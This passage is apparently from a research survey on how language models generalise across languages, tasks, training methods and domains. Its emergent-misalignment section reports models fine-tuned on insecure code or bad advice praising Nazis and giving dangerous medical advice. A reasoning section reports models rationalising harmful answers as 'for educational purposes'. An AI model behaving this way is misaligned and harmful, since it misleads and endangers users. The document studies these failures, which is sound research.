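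In *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), Guo, Tsai and colleagues used new facts instead. They trained six open models on documents in one language about films, songs and sports matches from after the models' training cutoffs, then asked questions in four other languages. Depending on the model, 57–75% of the questions answered correctly in the training language were also answered correctly in another. Results were weaker for Japanese and Mandarin than for English, French and Spanish, and transfer from English to Japanese was often worse than the reverse. Larger models did better, but the gains shrank with size.

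These figures look much higher than Gaber and colleagues', but each question had only four options, so a model that transferred nothing would still answer about a quarter correctly. A model could also make a good guess at some answers, such as the theme of a pop song's lyrics. The measure is the transfer score that Bajpai and colleagues criticise, so differences between the models partly reflect how well each learned the documents in the first place.

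### Do these results conflict?

HAT compares a model's answers across languages, regardless of how it learned them, while CL_eq measures how much a document in one language helps the model answer questions in another. A model can therefore have a nearly perfect HAT score and a CL_eq score of zero. For example, a model that learned that Paris is the capital of France separately from English and Arabic texts would answer correctly in both languages without any transfer. Bajpai and colleagues' high scores in maths do not prove transfer on their own, since the web contains school maths in many languages. Dobler and colleagues' results are better evidence that skills transfer, although their models were also pretrained on many languages.

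ECLeKTic is harder to explain this way, because its facts come from articles in a single language. Google's Gemini 3 Flash still had a HAT score of 84.6 on it, though other websites may have reported the same facts in more languages. Written reasoning also seems to help. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.7 with it and 60.4 without it. About 96% of its reasoning tokens were in English even when the question was in another language, though Bajpai and colleagues did not see it translating whole questions first. Gaber and colleagues' models were much smaller and answered without written reasoning. Nobody has measured CL_eq for a model like Gemini.

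The two studies agree where they overlap. Of Bajpai and colleagues' 20 models, 19 had their lowest HAT score on ECLeKTic. ECLeKTic was also the only benchmark on which script clearly mattered, with an average of 79.1 for target languages that share the source language's script and 61.7 for the others. This gap would be expected if facts transfer more easily between languages that share tokens.

The Persian study is also more consistent with Gaber and colleagues' results than it first seems. Their invented facts appeared at most 1,000 times in each language, and in the Persian study, facts about subjects that rare in English barely transferred either. Transfer may become noticeable only for facts that appear very often in the training data.

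### What does another language add to pretraining?

Languages can help each other in pretraining even if they share few facts. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured this by how well a model predicts text. They first trained a model on d = 42 billion tokens of a target language and noted its loss. They then trained a second model on an even mixture of the target and a source language, and counted the tokens, B, that it needed to reach the same loss. The transfer score is

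2 − B/d

If the source language neither helps nor hurts, the second model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, and the score is 0. The score is 0.5 if the model needs 63 billion tokens and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion.

Longpre and colleagues scored how much training on one language helps with another for all combinations of 38 languages, measuring 80 pairs directly and estimating the rest from other training signals. In the main set of 30 languages, English was among the five most helpful sources for 19, followed by French for 16. Pairs that shared a script scored higher on average (−0.23) than pairs that didn't (−0.39), and sharing a language family also helped. Outside closely related pairs, one language could help another without being helped much itself. Across all pairs, the correlation between scores in the two directions was only −0.11.

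Adding many languages also uses up a model's capacity, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues model the loss in each language as

L = L∞ + A K^φ / N^α + B K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The other letters are fitted constants, including B, which is no longer the token count above. The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. The positive φ means that adding languages requires a larger model, while the negative ψ means that each language needs slightly less text of its own.

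A developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total to support four times as many languages without a higher loss in any of them. Each language would need 32% less text, but training would take nearly four times as much computation.

These benefits are consistent with the near-zero transfer of invented facts. Gaber and colleagues' bilingual models also predicted text slightly better than models trained on one language's half of the data, so training on both languages helped in some way other than by transferring knowledge of particular facts.

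### Do languages share concepts inside a model?

Some researchers have looked for cross-lingual transfer in models' activations. On one view, the first layers convert any language into a shared set of concepts, the middle layers work with these, and the last layers convert the result back. Others think the middle layers work largely in English, or in whichever language dominated the training data.

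*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) supports the view that languages share some processing within a model. It examined how Llama 3.1 8B finds the opposite of a word in several languages. Some neurons (the individual units of the network) responded to the language of the prompt, and others responded to the meaning of the word regardless of language. The meaning neurons were in the early and middle layers, while the language neurons occurred throughout and were most common near the end.

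Models trained on different languages can organise facts in similar ways. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) took models that were each trained on a single language and fitted a rotation that maps one model's activations onto another's. Replacing activations in a non-English model with the English model's rotated activations for a country could shift the non-English model's prediction towards that country's capital. In one comparison, this worked for 85% of pairs, against about 50% for random activations and 98% for activations from the same model.

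But two languages can have a similar structure without the model being able to use it. In Gaber and colleagues' experiment, a simple mapping could also largely align the embeddings of the two copies of English, yet the model carried no facts over from one copy to the other. The researchers could fit a rotation from known translations, but the model had to learn the correspondence during training and did not.

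How many concepts a model shares between two languages also depends on its training data. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measured the overlap between the concepts active in English sentences and in their Mandarin translations, then subtracted the overlap expected from unrelated pairs. Almost no overlap remained for GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, but more remained for multilingual Llama and Qwen models.

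Martins and Dunn (2026) argue in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* that every layer carries information about the input's language. They ran Portuguese, Spanish and French versions of 400,000 sentences through Llama 3.2 1B and averaged the activations for each sentence. In the first, middle and last layers, 98–99% of sentences were closer to the average for their own language than to the averages for the others. This rules out middle layers that discard the input's language, but the languages could still share concepts, because an activation vector in this model has 2,048 numbers, enough to record both what a sentence means and which language it is in.

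Learning a second language can change how a model represents the first. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models that differed mainly in whether they learned English alone or with one of eight other languages. The researchers located 1,000 English concepts on scales such as red to white or individual to collective. After aligning the models' coordinates, they found that the bilingual models differed from the English-only models more than English-only models with different random starting weights differed from each other. The differences were largest in the middle layers, where a language-neutral set of concepts is supposed to be. Different second languages could move the same English concept in opposite directions.

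## Does training on some tasks improve performance on different ones?

A model may be given a new task as well as a new language. For example, a model trained to summarise and translate might be asked whether one sentence contradicts another.

Researchers first studied transfer between tasks through multitask training, where one model learns several tasks together in the hope that each helps the others. They tested the model on the same tasks it was trained on. Large pretrained models allowed a harder test, because a written instruction can describe a task the model has no training examples for. Instruction tuning fine-tunes a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, to make it better at following new instructions.

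### Holding out whole families of tasks

Two projects from 2021, FLAN and T0, tested instruction tuning with the same basic design:

1. Sort existing datasets into families, such as translation, sentiment or natural language inference.
2. Write several instructions for each dataset, such as "Does the first sentence imply the second?"
3. Leave out one or more families and fine-tune the model on the rest.
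4. Test the model on the missing families, giving it an instruction but no solved examples.

Leaving whole task families out of training matters because a model trained on one natural language inference dataset has already learned the task when it is tested on another.

Google created FLAN by fine-tuning a model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 datasets. Average accuracy on three held-out task families rose as the number of training families increased from one to seven, with no sign of levelling off. But instruction tuning lowered held-out accuracy in versions with eight billion parameters or fewer. This was not a strict size limit, since T0, with 11 billion parameters, often did better on held-out tasks than versions of GPT-3 up to 16 times its size.

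The held-out task families were excluded only from instruction tuning, so a model may have acquired the skills in pretraining and learned from instruction tuning only when to use them.

### Does a model learn a new rule from examples or select a familiar one?

The same doubt applies to in-context learning. A model that sees "cat → tac, dog → god" and then reverses "bird" may have learned the rule from the prompt or recognised a rule it already knew.

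Researchers can separate these explanations by training small transformers on mathematical functions. Each prompt lists inputs and outputs of one function, and the model must predict the output for another input. Garg and colleagues showed in 2022 that a transformer trained this way could predict the values of new linear functions about as accurately as least squares, the standard method for fitting a line. It must have learned a general procedure, since it had never seen those functions.

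Raventós and colleagues (2023) then limited the number of functions in training. If a model knows M functions with weights w₁ to w_M, and the outputs contain random noise with variance σ², the best way to select among them is to average the weights according to how well each fits the examples:

ŵ = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σᵢ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the squared error of function i on the examples. A model that can learn any linear function should instead behave like ridge regression:

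ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X holds the example inputs, y the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose a model has trained only on lines through zero with slopes 1 and 3, and the examples come from a line with slope 5. The first formula gives a slope close to 3, and the second gives one close to 5 if there are enough examples. The transformers followed the first formula when they had trained on few functions and the second when they had trained on many.

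The variety of the training functions matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* reports a similar transition when the training functions covered a wider region of the space of linear functions. However, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2023) found that transformers trained on several classes of function were good at identifying which class a prompt came from but did badly on combinations of functions from two classes.

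Language tasks are harder to classify as new or familiar. To test whether stating a rule first helps with them, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked models to write a general strategy from three solved examples before seeing the question. Without special training, this lowered accuracy on held-out tasks from BIG-Bench, a public collection of varied tasks, for all five models tested. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 61.7%.

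They then used reinforcement learning to train the small model Qwen3-4B to write strategies, rewarding it when a frozen copy of the model used them to answer correctly. Accuracy on the held-out tasks rose to 63.0%, from 53.3% for the original model given only examples. Ordinary training on many tasks presented as examples, with the same computation, gave 28.7%.

After training, the strategies also changed much less when Wang, Wang and colleagues removed one of the three examples. They take this as evidence that the model generalises across examples instead of copying one. But the result would be the same if the model had become better at recognising familiar types of task, and BIG-Bench tasks may be familiar because the benchmark has been public for years.

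### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Besides reinforcement learning (RL), developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared the two by changing a rule between training and test.

In the card game, the model has to combine the numbers on four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learns to move by compass directions and then has to use "left" and "right". The prompt always states the current rule. Some versions use images, and two further tests keep the rules but change what the images show. Each method started from the same partly trained 11-billion-parameter Llama model and used the same amount of computation.

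| What changed in the test | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Directions, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Directions, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Colour of the suits | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

RL did better than SFT in every test, although it gained only about three points when the card values changed. Without an initial round of SFT, every RL run on the card game failed because the model's answers were too disorganised to score. The model could revise its answer after a program had checked it. RL improved accuracy on the changed card game by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking but by only 0.48 points with one.

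"SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" is too broad a claim about supervised fine-tuning (SFT). FLAN and T0 both used SFT and improved on held-out tasks, and Chu and colleagues cite FLAN's success. Their SFT data contained one fixed rule, whereas FLAN's contained dozens of tasks.

### Does training in mathematics help elsewhere?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. They found that models trained with reinforcement learning consistently carried their gains in mathematics over to other tasks better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning.

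These models also differed in size and data, so the researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths questions. The SFT version learned from correct solutions written by a larger model, and the RL version learned only from a reward for correct final answers.

| Benchmark | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
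| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (detecting false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

SFT helped with science and planning, and the largest differences are on tasks that need little reasoning. HaluEval questions normally require a yes-or-no answer, so the SFT model's score of 2.3% is far worse than guessing. The model had probably stopped answering in the expected form, which is a failure but not the same as losing the underlying ability.

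Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index:

TI = 100 × ΔR / ΔR_maths

ΔR is the average relative gain on a group of benchmarks, and ΔR_maths is the same for mathematics. Individual scores are a better guide than the index, which can mislead because a small gain in maths inflates it and because it depends heavily on benchmarks where the base model scored low. For example, the average maths score of a second SFT model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, rose only from 27.7 to 32.3. Its index for other reasoning tasks was 741.5, compared with 79.6 for the RL model, mostly because its planning score rose from 10.7 to 69.3.

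### Can better data close the gap?

Several later studies argue that earlier comparisons gave SFT poor data or too little training. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame SFT's poor results on training prompts that never vary. If "up" always means up in training, a model can learn the task without using the part of the prompt that defines the commands.

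They tested this with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. After training with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", the model had to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead. In a second test, the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring program accepted only the old words. A model that had lost the ability to solve puzzles would fail both tests, while one that ignored the new instructions would pass the second.

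| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Original puzzles | Numbered commands | Larger grid, two boxes | Old words still accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| SFT on answers, varied commands | 91% | 89% | 9% | 0% |
| SFT with written reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 3% |
| SFT with written reasoning, varied commands | 100% | 98% | 40% | 0% |
| RL after a short round of SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% | 0% |

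The last column shows that the first model could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instructions. Varying the instructions fixed this but did not help with harder puzzles. Solving more of those required written reasoning in the training data. The comparison with RL is less certain, because the written reasoning came from a model that had already gone through RL on the same task, and the RL version of a second model, Llama, solved only 43% of the original puzzles.

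Short training is another possible cause of weak transfer. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with long written solutions. After one pass through the data, they found the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues. Over eight passes, scores on many other tasks first fell and then recovered. The LiveCodeBench score rose from 37.5% before training to 55.1%, and the IFEval score from 64.2% to 68.9%.

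Training a model on solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, raised its score on graduate-level science questions from 44.1% to 53.0%. The model may have learned a way of working more than it learned mathematics. Ren and colleagues suggest that it picked up habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Weaker models tended to copy the length of the solutions without becoming more accurate. The training did transfer in strong models, but it also made them more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes".

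The two methods also usually learn from different amounts of data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared RL using eight attempts at each problem with SFT using one correct solution. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on general reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT did worse. Training SFT on as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, nearly closed the gap. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match RL's total, closed it. The incorrect attempts may have helped because many of their intermediate steps were right.

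SFT did better than RL when 90% of this larger dataset came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a stronger model. SFT can therefore match RL, but here it did so by imitating a model that RL had already produced. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the base model scored 9.2 and one SFT model scored 1.1. Guessing would do about as well as the base model and better than the SFT model, so part of the measured difference probably comes from the format of the answers.

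### Drift from the base model

A fourth explanation is how far fine-tuning moves a model from its starting point. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured this as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's outputs before and after fine-tuning, using prompts from the new task. Models that moved further forgot more of their earlier abilities. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an R² of 0.96 for this relationship across several kinds of SFT and RL.

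Reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, because it trains on answers the model itself generates. If several ways of solving a task earn the same reward, reinforcement learning favours those closest to the model's existing behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model towards the answers in the dataset, however different they are from its own.

This account fits Hou and colleagues' finding that solutions from the RL-trained version of a model can be better SFT data than solutions from a stronger but less similar model. It explains forgetting better than it explains new abilities. Lin and colleagues found that adding a penalty for moving away from the base model improved SFT's results on renamed commands, but varying the commands in training improved them more. A model can stay close to its starting point and still ignore a part of the prompt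 that never changed in training.

### Emergent misalignment

Unwanted behaviour can spread between tasks too. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

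The model gave such answers to eight open-ended questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers chose those questions afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

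Two control experiments helped to identify the cause of the misalignment. A model trained on secure code for the same requests did not become misaligned, so learning to write code was not enough to cause it. A model trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class, did not become misaligned either, so the insecure code alone was not enough. Betley and colleagues suggested that it matters whether the answers imply bad intentions.

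Later work makes the second control look less convincing. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated it with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. When they added text about preparing materials for a class, so that the questions resembled the training data, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

A remedy for misalignment can appear to work but fail when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversations, and it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When the model was told to write its answers as Python strings, the rate rose to 25.0%. Further training on harmless examples worked better. After 10,000 examples, the rate was 0.41% with the Python instruction and close to zero without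 it.

### How common is it?

Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models on 240 new prompts, comparing each model with a copy trained on secure code. They reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models showed it in both training runs, and each of those had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that alignment fell in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models above that size.

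Small models can also become broadly misaligned, because other training data can have a stronger effect than insecure code. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, after which more than 40% of its answers to a broad set of questions were misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found broad misalignment after training on bad advice in several fields, in models without safety training, and after RL that rewarded wrong answers.

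Longer training can increase both useful and harmful generalisation. The open models that Schreiber and Goldstein studied usually became misaligned late in training on insecure code. On average, they had learned 93% of the task before their alignment measurably declined, so stopping early kept most of the skill and avoided the misalignment. In the maths training that Ren and colleagues studied, stopping early would have lost much of the benefit.

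### Why does misaligned behaviour spread?

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI think fine-tuning activates a character that the model already represents. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, and found a feature linked to toxic characters that became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

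Their RL result supports this view. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so RL is unlikely to have taught the model a malicious character from scratch. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of similar features in four open models. The pretraining documents most closely associated with these features included recurring stories about villains and domination.

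Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is ordinary generalisation to similar inputs. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the model's activations:

d = 1 − cos(h, c)

Here h is the activation vector for the test prompt and c is the average vector for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more malicious answers. The correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers averaged scores within groups of prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so distance probably predicts individual answers less well.

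They also rewrote the training data without changing its content, turning medical advice into code and insecure code into advice. Misalignment was lower whenever the data took the form of code, by about half on average. This may explain why bad advice affects small models more than insecure code does, since most test questions also ask for advice or opinions.

Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation, partly because a model prompted to act evil shows no such relationship with distance. That is good evidence against a complete change of character, but it does not rule out a character that appears only in some contexts, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results. Distance also predicts only where the behaviour will spread, so it cannot explain why a model trained to write careless-looking code praises Nazis instead of giving careless answers. An association learned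 from stories about villains might explain this.

Other researchers still consider the cause unsettled. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), measured rates of misalignment change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and some apparent misalignment may be a general loss of ability. Its benchmark therefore compares each fine-tuned model with its original version and with a copy trained on harmless data. It also measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately from capability.

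## How well do models hold up across subjects, styles and dates?

Sometimes the task stays the same and only the text changes, as when a classifier trained on product reviews has to judge tweets. Researchers call this a change of domain, although Hupkes and colleagues point out that "domain" has no precise definition. It usually means a collection of texts that share a topic or style. Štefánik (2022), in *Methods for Estimating and Improving Robustness of Language Models*, adds genre and register, and uses "domain" interchangeably with "distribution". In practice, researchers often define domains by whatever labels came with the data. In *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with natural shifts, a domain can be a hospital, a reviewer or a code repository.

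How different two domains look is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model will lose. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the language model T5-large to label Amazon reviews as positive, negative or neutral, then tested it on six other datasets. They also measured how similar each dataset's average embedding was to that of the Amazon reviews, with 100 meaning identical.

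| Test data | Similarity to Amazon reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 100 | 90.9% |
| DSC (other product reviews) | 86.0 | 95.6% |
| DynaSent (sentences chosen or written to be hard for models) | 57.3 | 47.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 49.2 | 89.3% |
| IMDb film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7% |
| SST (single sentences from film reviews) | 33.7 | 75.2% |
| SemEval (tweets) | 24.7 | 49.9% |

DynaSent is closer to the Amazon reviews than Yelp is, but the model was only about half as accurate on DynaSent. DSC and IMDb have no neutral reviews, which probably explains why the model did better on them than on the Amazon reviews.

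The new domain may also be harder for every model, so the shift may not explain all of the lost accuracy. *Measuring the Robustness of Natural Language Processing Models to Domain Shifts* therefore uses two measures. The source drop is the model's accuracy in the old domain minus its accuracy in the new one. The target drop is the accuracy of a model trained on the new domain minus the original model's accuracy there. The Amazon classifier's source drop on tweets was 41 points. If a classifier trained on tweets scored 70% on them, the target drop would be only 20 points, and the other 21 would be due to tweets being harder to classify.

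### The Ben-David bound

A theorem that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010 limits how badly a classifier can do in a new domain. For tasks with two possible labels,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the classifier, ε_S(h) is its error rate in the source domain, where it was trained, and ε_T(h) is its error rate in the target domain. Any two classifiers that the learning method could have produced disagree on some share of the inputs in each domain. The divergence term, ½ d(S, T), is the largest difference between those two shares across all such pairs. λ is the lowest total error, ε_S + ε_T, that any single one of these classifiers could achieve.

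The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier with that lowest total error.

1. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement there.
2. By the definition of divergence, they disagree at most ½ d(S, T) more often in the target domain than in the source domain.
3. In the source domain, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

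Adding these together gives the bound, because ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = λ. A large λ can mean that the two domains require different answers to the same input. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara, so a classifier that sees only that sentence can't be right about both.

The bound rarely gives a useful number. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 5% of software reviews, and the same method could have produced two classifiers that agree on every software review but disagree on 60% of cosmetics reviews. The bound is then at least 65%, while a coin toss would be wrong only 50% of the time. Neural networks are so flexible that such pairs are easy to find, which pushes the divergence term towards its maximum of 1. Calculating λ also requires labelled examples from the target domain, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. With language models,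 outsiders often cannot inspect the source data either, and most outputs are not a choice between two labels. Štefánik reports that a related family of bounds, based on a model's capacity, is also too wide to use in practice.

### Accuracy on the line

Accuracy in a new domain is often much more predictable than the theory suggests. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained thousands of image classifiers and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. The points lay close to a straight line:

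Φ⁻¹(a₂) = m Φ⁻¹(a₁) + c

Here a₁ is accuracy on familiar data, a₂ is accuracy on shifted data, and m and c are constants for that pair of datasets. Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If m = 1 and c = −0.5, a model with 84% accuracy on familiar data should score 69% on shifted data, and one with 98% should score 94%.

The linear fit had an R² of at least 0.94 for nine of the ten shifts in Miller and colleagues' main summary. Changing the architecture, the amount of training data or the length of training usually moved a model along the same line. This pattern resembles the earlier finding that accuracy in other languages rises almost linearly with accuracy in English.

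*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) extends the idea to how often pairs of models agree with each other, which researchers can measure without labels. The Ben-David bound uses a similar quantity, but for the worst possible pair of models rather than models that people have trained.

### Effective robustness

If better models generally do better on shifted data too, a high score there does not show that a model is unusually robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as

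ρ = a₂ − β(a₁)

where β(a₁) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with familiar accuracy a₁. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. Suppose the line predicts 68% for the first and 80% for the second. Their effective robustness is then +7 and −4 points, even though the second model is more accurate on both tests. A method can also raise effective robustness while making a model worse at everything, so Taori and colleagues recommend checking whether accuracy on the shifted data has actually risen.

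Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, applied this measure to more than 350 language models. They used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, as the familiar data, and 15 other sets, covering subjects such as news, medicine and film plots, as the shifted data. Most fine-tuned models followed the same trend, whatever their size or architecture. Models that answered from a prompt, with or without examples, scored well above that trend on the shifted data.

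However, prompting did not necessarily give better answers. The best fine-tuned model and the best model given examples in its prompt did about equally well on the 15 other sets, but the fine-tuned model scored more than ten points higher on SQuAD. The prompted model was more "robust" because its SQuAD score was lower. It had also seen at most a few SQuAD examples, so SQuAD was not its training distribution in the usual sense.

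Yuan and colleagues found a clearer advantage for prompting on shifted data. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five language tasks, each with one familiar dataset and three shifted ones. With enough training data, fine-tuned models did better on the familiar datasets, while large models such as GPT-3.5, given examples in the prompt, did better on the shifted ones. These models are now old, and later models may have trained on the test sets, which have been public for years.

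BOSS also shows that accuracy on shifted data does not always rise in a straight line with accuracy on familiar data. The relation was roughly straight for sentiment and for recognising names, but for question answering, shifted scores rose faster once familiar scores passed a certain point. In one test of natural language inference, shifted accuracy first fell as familiar accuracy rose, then recovered. This is weak evidence of a real reversal, because shifted accuracy stayed between about 28% and 38%, and guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%.

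### When better models do worse

The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data can also disappear. In one test, Miller and colleagues evaluated models on detecting tumours in tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation.

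In other cases, models that are more accurate on familiar data are less accurate on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this, and proves it for a linear classifier. Shortcuts, patterns that predict the right answer only in the training data, can have the same effect.

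If shortcuts are common, accuracy on the line should be rarer than it is. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most benchmarks do not change the shortcuts in a way that would lower the accuracy of models relying on them. They derive the conditions a shift must meet to expose such models, and find that most of the leading datasets still show accuracy on the line. Accuracy on the line may therefore mean that a benchmark is too easy for models that rely on shortcuts.

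Averages can also hide poor accuracy on one group. Suppose a test has two groups of 50 comments. A weak model gets 30 right in each group, and a stronger one gets 45 right in the first and 25 in the second. Overall accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, while accuracy on the second group falls from 60% to 50%.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for groups like the second one. Their method selects a fixed number of shifted examples to make the correlation between accuracy on familiar examples and accuracy on shifted ones as low as possible. They trained 710 classifiers, based on models from BERT to GPT-2, to detect toxicity in online comments. Across these classifiers, the correlation was positive for the full set of about 53,000 shifted comments but −0.3 or lower for a subset of 25,000.

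A search designed to find negative correlations tends to find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples using one set of models and measured the correlation on another. They also checked that the method was not just picking difficult examples. Across their datasets, which were mostly images, the correlation stayed strongly positive for random subsets and was near zero for the examples that models most often got wrong. Choosing the examples least similar to the training data did not reproduce the effect either.

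It is unclear whether the same thing happens in models trained on web data. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models without training them on the task, the correlations on the selected images were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, because both sets of images may have been new to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

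### The worst-off group

When researchers know which groups matter, they can measure accuracy on each one and report the lowest, known as worst-group accuracy. *WILDS* does this for the same collection of online comments. Each group is either the toxic or the harmless comments that mention one of eight identities, such as "female", "Muslim" or "Black". A classifier based on DistilBERT, a small language model, correctly classified 92.2% of all comments but only 56.0% of those in its worst group. One cause is that classifiers learn to associate certain identities with toxicity. Hupkes and colleagues cite a classifier that gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score.

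These groups all occur in the training data, so this is mainly a shift in frequency. The *WILDS* test on Amazon reviews instead uses reviewers who are not in the training data. The model has to predict each review's star rating, from one to five. Its average accuracy was 71.9%, but for the reviewer at the 10th percentile of accuracy it was 53.8%.

Part of that 18-point gap would exist even if the model's underlying accuracy were the same for every reviewer. With 75 reviews per person, for example, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at about 65%. Reviewers also differ in how they use the stars. One in the training data gave five stars to shoes whose colour "fades very quickly", and another might have given three for the same words. p(y | x) then differs between people, so a model given only the review cannot always be right.

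### Dialects, specialist fields and later dates

The dialect a text is written in can affect accuracy, much as the identities of the people it mentions can. Blodgett and colleagues reported in 2016 that tools for identifying languages and parsing sentences did worse on tweets in African-American English than on tweets associated with white speakers. Those tools are far older than today's language models, so the finding shows that dialect can matter but is weak evidence of how large the problem is now.

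In specialist fields, how much accuracy a model loses depends heavily on how much of the field it has seen. In *WILDS*, a model that completes Python code predicted 75.4% of class and method names correctly in familiar repositories and 67.9% in new ones. The drop is modest because most Python projects have a lot in common. But models failed almost completely in the new programming languages Gleam and MoonBit.

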